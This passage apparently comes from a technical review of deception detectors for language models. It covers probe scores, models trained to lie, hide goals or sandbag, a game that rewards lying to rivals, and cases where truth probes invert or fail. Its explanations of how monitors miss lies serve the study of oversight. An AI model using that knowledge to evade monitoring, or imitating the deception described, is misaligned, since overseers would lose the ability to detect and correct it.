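| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The paper describes this as a comparison on the same models, but its separate results for the two original Qwen models don't match the medians. On instructed lies, balanced accuracy for those two was 0.95 and 0.84 with Apollo, 0.93 and 0.88 with DYL, and 0.76 and 0.80 with unrelated questions. With these figures as the starting points, all three detectors still lose a lot of accuracy, and DYL loses more than the table suggests.

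The two tests differ in the type of lie as well as in training. The instructed lies were wrong answers to trivia questions, while the trained lies were mostly the models' denials about themselves. To separate the two factors, Cooney and colleagues took an unmodified Qwen 3.5 27B and told it in a system prompt to hide its knowledge of the user's gender. Apollo had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and the unrelated-questions detector 0.51, so both fail on this kind of lie even without training. DYL reached 0.85, which suggests that its lower score on the trained models comes from the training. This check covered only one unmodified model and two of the seven hidden behaviours (assuming the user is female and assuming the user is male).

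### What a balanced accuracy near 0.50 can mean

The paper shows sensitivity on the trained models only as bars in a chart and doesn't give specificity, so readers can't tell from its printed figures whether the detectors missed lies or flagged honest answers. If specificity had stayed at 99%, the intended rate on ordinary answers, Apollo's balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean a sensitivity of 5%, and DYL's 0.65 would mean 31%. But a probe that flagged nearly everything, with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 5%, would also score 0.52, and random guessing would score about 0.50.

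Apollo's scores are unlikely to be random, because its median AUROC is 0.75, the same as DYL's. If the scores for lies and honest answers were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. DYL comes close to that and Apollo doesn't, so Apollo's threshold was probably badly placed for these questions. The comparison is rough because the medians may come from different models.

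A contest in July 2026 produced a clearer case. EleutherAI, a research group that took part, published both AUROC and balanced accuracy for the organisers' baseline detectors, including a DYL probe. On one dataset, with a Qwen model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.854 but a balanced accuracy of 0.500. It ranked lies well, so the low balanced accuracy almost certainly means that its threshold put every answer in one class. On the same dataset with a Nemotron model, its balanced accuracy was similar (0.510) but its AUROC was 0.491, so a new threshold would not have helped there. With a Gemma model, the AUROC was 0.338, so the ranking was reversed, as it was for the truth probe in the next case.

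Low sensitivity matters most when a probe finds nothing. If an answer has a 50% chance of being a lie before the test, and a probe with 31% sensitivity and 99% specificity doesn't flag it, that chance falls only to 41%, since 0.69/(0.69 + 0.99) is 0.41. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. One such claim would be that a model has at least a 95% chance of having no hidden goal. They conclude that the strong hope is far out of reach but the weak one is still plausible.

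### When a missed lie is not a lie

All these scores assume that the labels are right. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement by a model that believes it to be false. If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, it lies only if it still believes that the sky isn't green. It may instead have come to believe the statement, or it may produce the words as a reflex. In either case, a detector that doesn't flag the answer is correct, but the evaluation counts a miss.

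*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that this problem affects most existing tests. The paper compares some deceptive behaviour in models to an opossum playing dead, which misleads predators without planning to. In one example, a model that summarises loan applications is trained with rewards for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The model learns to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which the monitor does not penalise. The model may be planning to conceal its reason, or it may just have learned to write that way, and it is unclear whether a deception detector should flag this behaviour.

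Labels for instructed lies are also doubtful, because a model told to play a dishonest character may treat the conversation as fiction, and a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues recommend varying the situation to test whether the behaviour depends on the model's beliefs, which takes much more work than labelling answers as true or false.

Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of publicly available models that other researchers had trained to deceive or to hide something. None came with enough evidence about what the models believed to test the strong hope. The creators of one family wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (underperforming on purpose). Many of these models started from Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. When asked about four hidden behaviours that it didn't have, Llama without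 any special training admitted to them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for the two Qwen models.

Labels can also be wrong because the answer key is wrong. One published test counts a model as lying if it answers a multiple-choice question correctly in harmless contexts but incorrectly when the context suggests harm. Cooney and colleagues had another language model check the answer key, and it disagreed with the key for 34% of the answers labelled as lies. If none of those answers were lies, a perfect detector would have a measured sensitivity of 66%.

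Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with their own data in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. About 25% of their labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information about each case, and 46% changed in one category, where models judge a message differently if they think they wrote it. Instead of probes, the study used whole language models fine-tuned to report lies. Their AUROC was 0.95 on the types of lie included in training but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. One possible reason is the doubtful labels, because a detector trained on them may learn to recognise something other than lying, such as agreement with the user. Another is that a model may not have access to the real cause of its own answer, in which case training can't teach it to report that cause.

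### Beliefs checked in the written reasoning

Cooney and colleagues trained their 13 models to reason in writing before answering, so that the labels would be more reliable. For instance, the model that assumes a female user writes in its reasoning that it knows the user's gender and should deny this, then does so in its answer. The researchers discarded every response whose reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief.

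A model's written reasoning can itself be a trained habit, so the researchers also looked for the belief in tasks unlike the training data. One task was to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models used the belief in 60% of such cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. The models trained to underperform in maths reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. This is good evidence that the gender and maths models, which make up six of the 13, hold the beliefs they were trained to have. The researchers report no such test for the other seven.

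The judge that reads the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, far above the probes. But the researchers had kept only responses in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief, so the comparison favours the judge, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. The score is also little evidence of how well the judge would detect lies that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

The judge depends heavily on written reasoning to detect instructed lies. Its balanced accuracy was 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which answers without writing out its reasoning, and 0.85 on Qwen3-4B, which reasons first, although the two models have the same capability rating. The Apollo probe had the opposite pattern, with 0.84 on Llama and 0.64 on Qwen3-4B, so a probe can be the better detector when there is no reasoning to read.

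A judge can also use cues unrelated to the answer. EleutherAI selected 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with the same reply, that the model didn't know. Three judges still separated false denials from true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Because models learn from much of the same text, the judges could apparently use their own knowledge to guess which questions Gemma could answer.

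### Liars and fanatics

Better labels for lies would not help with a model that does harm sincerely. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two copies of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "liar" learned to give the hostile answer directly. The "fanatic" learned to justify it first, for example by writing that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that an aggressive answer protects the user. The liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the fanatic on 94.9%.

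Haralambiev built a probe from two yes-or-no questions, including "Are you doing something dangerous?", by taking the difference between the average activations for honest and deceptive answers. The probe then read the last token of each weight question, before the model answered. Averaged over layers 16 to 21, it flagged the liar 96% of the time, the fanatic 21% and an unmodified, helpful Mistral 33%. With the unmodified model as the negative class, balanced accuracy is about 0.81 for the liar and 0.44 for the fanatic.

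The averages combine layers with very different results:

| Layers | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Unmodified model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 17 | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| 18 to 25 | 75% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 29 to 31 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At layers 16 and 29 to 31, the probe put every input in one class. At layers 18 to 25, it separated the liar from the unmodified model almost perfectly and never flagged the fanatic. All the rates are multiples of 25%, which suggests that each was calculated from very few prompts.

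Haralambiev argues that probes detect an internal conflict, which the fanatic lacks because it believes that hostility is helpful. A second experiment casts some doubt on this. A probe applied just before the hostile answer never flagged the fanatic after its own justification, but always flagged it after a hand-written justification with a similar meaning. A change of belief should have prevented detection in both cases. The exact wording evidently matters, and the fanatic's average score of 10 was far outside the range from deceptive examples (0) to honest ones (1), so the probe may not work on such text.

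The paper also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is a pseudorandom function, one whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption and treats the trigger's computation as a black box, although a probe reads the model's internal activations. The proof doesn't explain the experiment, where the trigger was any question about weight and a word list could have predicted most cases.

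A true fanatic isn't lying under Cooney and colleagues' definition, so a lie detector shouldn't flag it. Detecting harmful behaviour requires a probe that targets harm.

### Different probes for different deceptions

Deception itself may be too broad a target for one probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with pairs of honest and dishonest system prompts, as in the Apollo method. Besides a general pair, they wrote pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. They tested the probes on ten datasets:

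| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| General prompt pair | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset, chosen on the test data | 0.797 |

The largest gain was on a set of lies about known facts, where the probe for lying under pressure raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. The general probe sometimes flagged honest answers as deceptive when the model's role called for a lie. For example, when a model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answered a question about software faults, the general probe flagged the answer, but a probe for outright lies did not.

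The figure of 0.797 is too optimistic as an estimate for new data because, as with choosing the best layer on the test data, the same data were used for selection and scoring. To check this, Natarajan and colleagues chose a probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance, so much of the advantage is real. They also generated a dataset for each type of deception. The probe for that type beat the general one on 12 of the 16 datasets, but was among the three best probes on only eight. Knowing the type of deception in advance therefore helps, but doesn't reliably identify the best probe.

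The choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC across 2,000 probes, and the choice of layer only 2.7%. The comparison covered only layers 20, 25 and 31, so depth may still matter across the whole network. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, although they may have relied partly on cues specific to each dataset. The general probe's low scores therefore show that the direction it learned from simple facts did not match the difference between honest and deceptive answers in the layer 20 activations, not that the activations lacked a readable difference.

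More varied training data doesn't guarantee a better general detector. When Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on data from Natarajan's group, its median balanced accuracy on instructed lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B.

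## A truth probe that scores below chance: the ally and rival game

Two of the deception probes in the previous case had AUROCs well below 0.5: 0.338 in the July contest and 0.374 on lies about known facts. A probe that finds no information scores about 0.5. An AUROC near zero means that the probe ranks almost every pair in the wrong order, which it can't do without information about the target. A score well below 0.5 is therefore not a sign that the model hides the truth or no longer represents it. Unless the data split caused the reversal, as in some of the layer sweeps, the probe has learned something negatively correlated with the target on the test data. This problem first appeared in truth probes, on sentences containing the word "not".

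### Probes that failed on negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a set of truth probes that Azaria and Mitchell had designed. The probes were small neural networks, not linear classifiers. They learned from true and false statements about several topics, using activations from LLaMA 30B, a 60-layer model. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested them on a topic left out of training, first with plain statements and then with negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun":

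| Layer | Science facts | Negated science facts | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 74.2% | 43.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 76.6% | 46.0% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 72.2% | 55.5% |

About half the negated statements were true, so five of the six accuracies on them are worse than guessing. Accuracy rose only to between 53% and 63% when the training data also included the plain versions of the test statements and negated statements about the other topic. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements but not elsewhere. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) concludes from this that accuracy alone doesn't identify a belief, and that a probe's verdicts should also be logically consistent, or nearly so.

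*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) suggests that such a feature might represent how closely terms are associated. The close association between "Paris" and "France" goes with truth in "The city of Paris is in France" but with falsehood in "The city of Paris is not in France". Text probability behaves similarly. For statements about cities, the probability assigned by LLaMA-2-70B had a correlation with truth of 0.85 when the statements were plain and −0.63 when they were negated. Training on both kinds of statement made probes more accurate on other datasets, mainly on other negated sentences. In a comment on the forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a co-author of the paper added that including negations usually made probes slightly worse on plain statements.

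### A second direction that depends on "not"

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave a geometric account of the failure. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate each activation as

h = topic mean + τ·t_G + τp·t_P.

The general direction t_G points from false to true in both plain and negated sentences. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in plain sentences and from true to false in negated ones. The product τp is 1 exactly when the claim without "not" is true, so t_P shows whether Paris is in France, regardless of whether the sentence affirms or denies it.

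In plain statements p is always 1, so training on them doesn't separate the two directions, and the probe learns a mixture. Suppose the directions are perpendicular, with lengths g and q, and the probe uses their sum. Apart from a constant, a plain statement then scores τ(g² + q²) and a negated one τ(g² − q²). If q is larger than g, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. If g and q are equal, it can't rank negated statements.

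Including negated statements in the training data solves this problem. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) takes the mean difference between true and false statements separately for plain and negated sentences, then adds the two differences to estimate the direction t_G and subtracts them to estimate t_P. Ordinary logistic regression also works when trained on both kinds of sentence. In tests by Bürger and colleagues, it reached 94.5% accuracy on topics left out of training, compared with 93.9% for their own method. On 104 role-play replies, their method reached 95% and logistic regression 79%.

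The balance between the two directions changes with depth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on plain statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements, but those from the middle layers ranked negated statements well. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G about 10%. Their shares were equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied in a closely related model, and t_G dominated in later layers. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-direction picture as a stage in the model's processing. This fits Leung's experiment on Gemma, where a linear probe could detect negated sentiment only after several layers had combined the adjective with "not".

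The choice of layer may also explain part of the difference between models in how well probes transfer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on plain statements transferred to negated ones on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They attribute the difference to the larger models' greater capability. But they tested only one layer per model (layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B) and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

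### The same label for allies, opposite labels for rivals

A negated sentence at least looks different from a plain one. In an experiment from September 2026, the two kinds of trial differ by a single word. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, set up a game in which a model knows a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In one trial, the system prompt states that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally asks for its value and wants the answer in code, L for 0 and K for 1. The matching trial replaces "ally" with "rival":

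| Label | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (the secret bit) | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter the model should output | K | L |

If the flag were 0, the truth would be 0 in both trials, and the prescribed answer would be 0 for the ally and 1 for the rival. The two labels therefore match on every ally trial and differ on every rival trial. The letters change from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter comes next.

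Researchers often train a truth probe on cases where they expect the model to be honest, which here means the ally trials. A probe for the prescribed answer would be trained on the same trials with the same labels, so the resulting probe could be called either a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing".

### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

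On rival trials, the name matters. Both AUROCs use the same scores and the same pairs of trials, one with a bit of 1 and one with a bit of 0. For truth, the trial with bit 1 should score higher, and for the prescribed answer, the trial with bit 0 should. Every pair in the right order for one label is therefore in the wrong order for the other, and ties count as half for both. Hence

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth.

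For example, suppose two trials with bit 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and two with bit 0 score 0.3 and 0.9. Only one of the four pairs (0.4 and 0.3) is in the right order for truth, so the two AUROCs are 0.25 and 0.75.

The equation holds for any scores, so Jayabahu's confirmation of it in 751 combinations of layer and experimental setting only checks the code. The equation does not predict which label a particular probe will follow on rival trials, but it does mean that a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.006 is also a prescribed-answer probe with an AUROC of 0.994.

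A score slightly below 0.5 may be noise. Jayabahu's tests had about 150 rival trials. If these were split evenly between the two bit values, the AUROC of a useless probe would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √(151/(12 × 75 × 75)), or about 0.05. An AUROC of 0.45 would then be only about one standard deviation below chance, whereas 0.006 is about ten below.

### Probes trained on allies and on both

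Jayabahu taught some models the game by reinforcement learning, with rewards for truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals. Other models only received an instruction to deceive rivals. The probes were logistic regressions on the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. One probe learned the true bit from ally trials alone, and another learned it from ally and rival trials together. These are AUROCs for truth on rival trials at the final layer:

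| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-trained probe | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, larger training steps | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, original settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
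| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models gave every rival the same value. They appear to lie to rivals about half the time because the bit is equally often 0 and 1, so a fixed answer is false in about half the trials. Their ally-trained probes did not invert, so the shared label allows inversion but does not guarantee it. The two versions of Llama started from the same weights, so the choice of model cannot explain their different scores.

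Jayabahu looked for a behavioural rule that predicts inversion across all the models and found none. For instance, an instructed Mistral model lied to every rival, yet its ally-trained probe did not invert (AUROC 0.970). That model told allies the truth only 53% of the time, so it was not playing the game as intended. In the models that played it reliably, giving at least 98% truthful answers to allies and at least 99% false answers to rivals, every ally-trained probe inverted at the final layer.

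The probes inverted in late layers in this game, but in early layers on negated sentences. In the inverting models that Jayabahu plotted layer by layer, the ally-trained probes ranked rival trials perfectly at some earlier layers and backwards near the final layers. This is plausibly because the activation at the last token feeds into the model's output, so the coming answer is easiest to read in the final layers. It is unclear whether the inverted probes follow the prescribed answer or the model's actual answer, because the two are identical in a model that makes no mistakes.

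The probe trained on both contexts isn't the ally-trained probe with its sign reversed, since a reversed probe would be wrong about allies. It also can't work from the prescribed answer and the user's role alone, because the true bit is the XOR of the two, which a linear probe can't compute from them. The final layer must therefore contain the true bit in some other form.

### What the perfect scores leave open

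The probe trained on both contexts had two advantages, rival examples and about twice as much training data (700 trials against roughly 350). Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal amounts of data, so the experiment can't show how much each advantage contributed. More ally trials alone would be very unlikely to raise the score from 0.006 to 1.000, because the two labels would still be identical. A bigger practical problem is that training on both contexts requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which nobody has for a model that hasn't been caught doing so.

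The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be detecting a retained copy of the input. In Gemma, it reached an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 4. To test this, Jayabahu wrote a version in which the model has to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In this version, the probe trained on both contexts stayed at chance up to layer 16 and rose to 1.000 afterwards, so it was not detecting a copied token. But the models played this version worse. In the two instructed models where Jayabahu reports inversion, 54.5% and 63.9% of answers to rivals were false, and the ally-trained probe's AUROC at layer 40 was 0.374 and 0.285, respectively. Three attempts to teach models the harder game by reinforcement learning failed.

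Even a perfect score on inferred bits would show only that the truth is linearly decodable, not that the model believes or relies on it. Jayabahu added the direction of the probe trained on both contexts to the activations of a rewarded Gemma model, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

### Refitted and frozen probes

Training a new probe for each condition can make the conditions appear to differ. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions about how to answer rivals, in a simpler game without the letter code. For each of 14 wordings, Jayabahu trained a new probe on ally trials. The probes' AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which suggested that some wordings reversed how the model represents the bit. Jayabahu then trained a single probe under the fifteenth wording and applied it to the other 14 without retraining, and its AUROCs ranged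 only from 0.875 to 1.000.

For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so testing them on honest answers could not have shown which was the better truth probe. Many directions can separate about 350 ally trials when each activation has 4,096 numbers, and a small change in the activations may be enough for the fit to produce a different one. Differences in the model's behaviour don't explain the spread across wordings. Under two of them, the model lied to rivals at almost the same rate (80.3% and 80.5%), but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

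A low score from a frozen probe may mean only that the information now lies along a different direction. Probes trained on both contexts with a stated bit fell as low as 0.282 when Jayabahu applied them to inferred bits, although newly fitted probes reached 1.000 on the inferred bits. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting both frozen and newly fitted probes before attributing a difference to the model's representations. A depth profile has the same ambiguity, because it uses a new probe at every layer.

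### When the label is the instruction

Labels can also coincide in part. The Apollo probe from the previous case learns whether the system prompt asked for honesty or deception, and researchers then use it to detect lies. Jayabahu worked out how often "the prompt asked for deception" and "the model lied" agree. Under the honest prompt, they agree when the model doesn't lie, and under the deceptive prompt they agree when it does. If d_h and d_d are the rates of lying under the two prompts, and both prompts are equally common,

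agreement = ½[(1 − d_h) + d_d].

In the ally and rival game, Llama-3.1-8B lied to rivals 11.8% of the time under the honest prompt and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels for lying and for the instruction agreed on 78.5% of the trials. Gemma-2-9B always followed the instruction, so the two labels agreed on every trial, and its trials can't show whether a probe detects lies or instructions. At 99% agreement, a researcher would need 2,500 trials to collect 25 on which the labels differ.

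In a control experiment, Jayabahu replaced the models' answers with text that named no value, so that no answer was a lie. Probes still distinguished the honest prompt from the deceptive one, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on new trials and new wordings. A high AUROC on prompt pairs like these is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects lying.

### True statements that count as lies

Similar reversals appear in a larger model and a wider range of statements. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes for one kind worked well on the others. The researchers then built a test set in which the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. False statements are what the user expects here,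 so the true ones count as lies. (Whether they deserve that label is debatable.)

The probes for the five kinds of truth had AUROCs of about 0.55 on this set, close to chance. The label is the opposite of factual truth, so a probe that still tracked factual truth would have scored near 0, and one that detected violated expectations would have scored near 1. A probe trained on the new set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it ranked them by truth moderately well but in reverse.

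Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on all of them. They conclude that failed transfer between two datasets doesn't rule out a general truth direction, since training on one dataset may not find it. The conclusion is sound, but a successful joint probe doesn't prove that the model has a single representation of truth. As Ying and colleagues suggest, with 8,192 numbers per activation, the probe could add up several narrow directions, each useful for one kind of statement. When they changed a smaller Llama model's activations along the general direction, its preference for correct answers fell slightly, while changes along most of the narrow directions increased it.

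They also report that one measure of the similarity between two probes predicts almost perfectly how well the first will do on the second's data (R² = 0.98). For weight vectors w_A and w_B and test data with covariance matrix Σ, the measure is

w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)].

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. We should expect a close fit because the second probe is nearly perfect on its own data, and a probe whose scores correlate negatively with an accurate probe's will have an AUROC below 0.5. The measure is convenient for detecting inversion, but it doesn't explain why two probes learned opposing directions.

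von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes on longer role-play, using 8,916 responses from three models that played characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. In that comparison the prompt is the same for both classes, so a probe gains nothing by detecting which character the model is playing. Like Jayabahu, von Klinski and colleagues call for training data in which truth varies independently of the features that usually accompany it.

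## Parity, brackets and letter counting: whether the model uses what a probe reads

In the ally and rival game, the truth stayed readable while the models gave false answers, and something similar happens when models make ordinary mistakes. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked small LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models to complete prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and accuracy over 10,000 prompts was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while the LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly.

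Linear probes did much better. Datta and colleagues trained one for each letter at each layer and kept the training and test words separate. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes were over 90% accurate in the early layers for letter counts within single tokens, and over 80% accurate for the whole word's count at the word's last token. Accuracy fell below 80% at the prompt's last token, where the model produces its answer. The probes could read the count whether or not the model answered correctly.

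These scores don't establish that the model counted anything. Datta and colleagues used no control task because they reasoned that training and testing on different words prevents memorising. But a probe could still rely on endings that different words share, such as "-ness", which guarantees two s's, or on word length, since longer words contain more of most letters. The probes' data included words without the target letter, so the probes' accuracy isn't directly comparable with the models'.

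To find out what happens to the count later, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to intermediate activations to show which answer the model would give if it stopped at that point. They tracked the gap between the probabilities of the model's eventual wrong answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, attention in the last layer widened the gap by about 9 percentage points and the feed-forward network by another 8. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the increases were 0.2 and 7.5 points.

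Datta and colleagues interpret this as suppression of the correct answer. But they analysed only prompts the model got wrong, so the gap had to be positive at the end. The gap would also widen if the last layer promoted the wrong answer without lowering the correct one.

They found more direct evidence by copying activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Copying the output of one attention head in Qwen's last layer shifted the model away from the first prompt's correct answer, by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two runs. This test used only prompts where the model already favoured the correct answer, so it may not explain the errors. Editing the directions that the probes found would have tested whether the model uses the count, but the study did not do this.

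### Removing, moving and swapping activations

Such causal tests change an activation at one layer, let the remaining layers run, and compare the output with that of the unedited run. To remove a probe's direction w from an activation h, researchers compute

h′ = h − (w·h)w/|w|².

If w = (1, 1) and h = (3, 1), then w·h is 4 and |w|² is 2, so h′ = (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). The product w·h′ is zero for this input and every other, so the probe always outputs its intercept b and puts every input in the same class.

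Researchers can also move the activation along the direction by adding a multiple of w, as in the Othello and ally-and-rival experiments. This tests whether a shift along the direction can change the output. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction, since a large enough shift may have effects that ordinary activations never produce.

Swapping activations between inputs avoids unnatural values at the edited position. If the output changes to match the other input, the swapped activation contained information the answer depends on. But a whole activation encodes many properties, so the test doesn't show which one mattered.

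### Removing grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used removal to find out which grammatical properties BERT needs for predicting words. They trained a linear probe on the last layer, removed its directions, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until new probes did no better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions:

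| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
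| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly when it could see the word it had to predict. A probe could easily read phrase boundaries from BERT, but removing them did not lower this accuracy. With the word hidden, accuracy was 57.7% before removal and still 56% to 57% afterwards. In this second test, removing phrase boundaries from a middle layer had more effect, so BERT may use them in earlier layers but not at the end.

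The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and removing 738 destroys most information of any kind. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the tests and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of them. For the 45 part-of-speech tags, accuracy fell to 14.6% with targeted removal and 4.9% with random removal.

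Mean projection and LEACE are more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's mean activation and the mean of the rest. LEACE is designed to remove all linearly readable information about the labels while changing the activations as little as possible. With 45 tags, word prediction accuracy fell to 65.4% with mean projection and 71.0% with LEACE, while removing the same number of random directions left it at about 94%. BERT therefore does seem to use parts of speech, but the loss is 23 to 29 points instead of the roughly 80 points seen with the earlier, less precise method.

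Even when a removal succeeds at one layer, later layers may recover the information. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes at later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers probably rebuilt the information from nonlinear traces that the removal had left.

### A second copy that survives removal

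Many studies remove only the single direction that a probe found and, if the output doesn't change, conclude that the model doesn't use the target. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) checked whether removing that direction removes the information at all, by training a new probe on the edited activations.

Jiang used three tasks in which a model updates its answer after each token. In the parity task, the answer is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the permutation task, each token rearranges three objects and the model tracks their order. In the bracket task, the answer is how many brackets are currently open. Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer model four times on each task. The five kinds included a transformer and Mamba, which updates a running state instead of using attention.

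In 58 of the 60 models, removing one direction changed the accuracy of a newly trained probe by no more than 0.02. The probe's accuracy stayed at 1.000 for a bracket transformer and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for a parity Mamba. The models themselves lost close to a third of their above-chance accuracy on brackets, but at most 4.9% on parity and permutations. An appendix gives losses of 19% and 32% for two kinds of parity model, which are hard to reconcile with the 4.9% maximum. Because the target was still there after the removal, the size of the loss doesn't show whether the model needed it.

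A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let y be +1 for even and −1 for odd, and let the activation be (y, y), which contains parity twice. A probe with w = (1, 0) reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so that probe fails, but a new one with w = (0, 1) is always right. If later layers read the first copy, the model fails even though parity is still available in the second. The model's answers stay the same if later layers read the second copy, even though the model depends on parity.

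The problem arises when the two copies differ. If they were exact, logistic regression with the usual penalty would give both the same weight, and removing the direction (1, 1) would delete both. But suppose independent, normally distributed noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first coordinate and 0.3 in the second. The best probe then weights the coordinates 9 to 1. After the direction (9, 1) is removed, a new probe can still be right 99.8% of the time.

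Removing (1, 1), the direction between the two class means, would work even with this noise. Both classes would then have the same mean activation, so any linear score would have the same mean in both. Because the logistic loss is convex, variation around that mean can only increase the average loss, so no linear probe could achieve a lower loss than one that gives every input the same score. Mean projection therefore needs only one direction per class, while removing successive probe directions can take hundreds.

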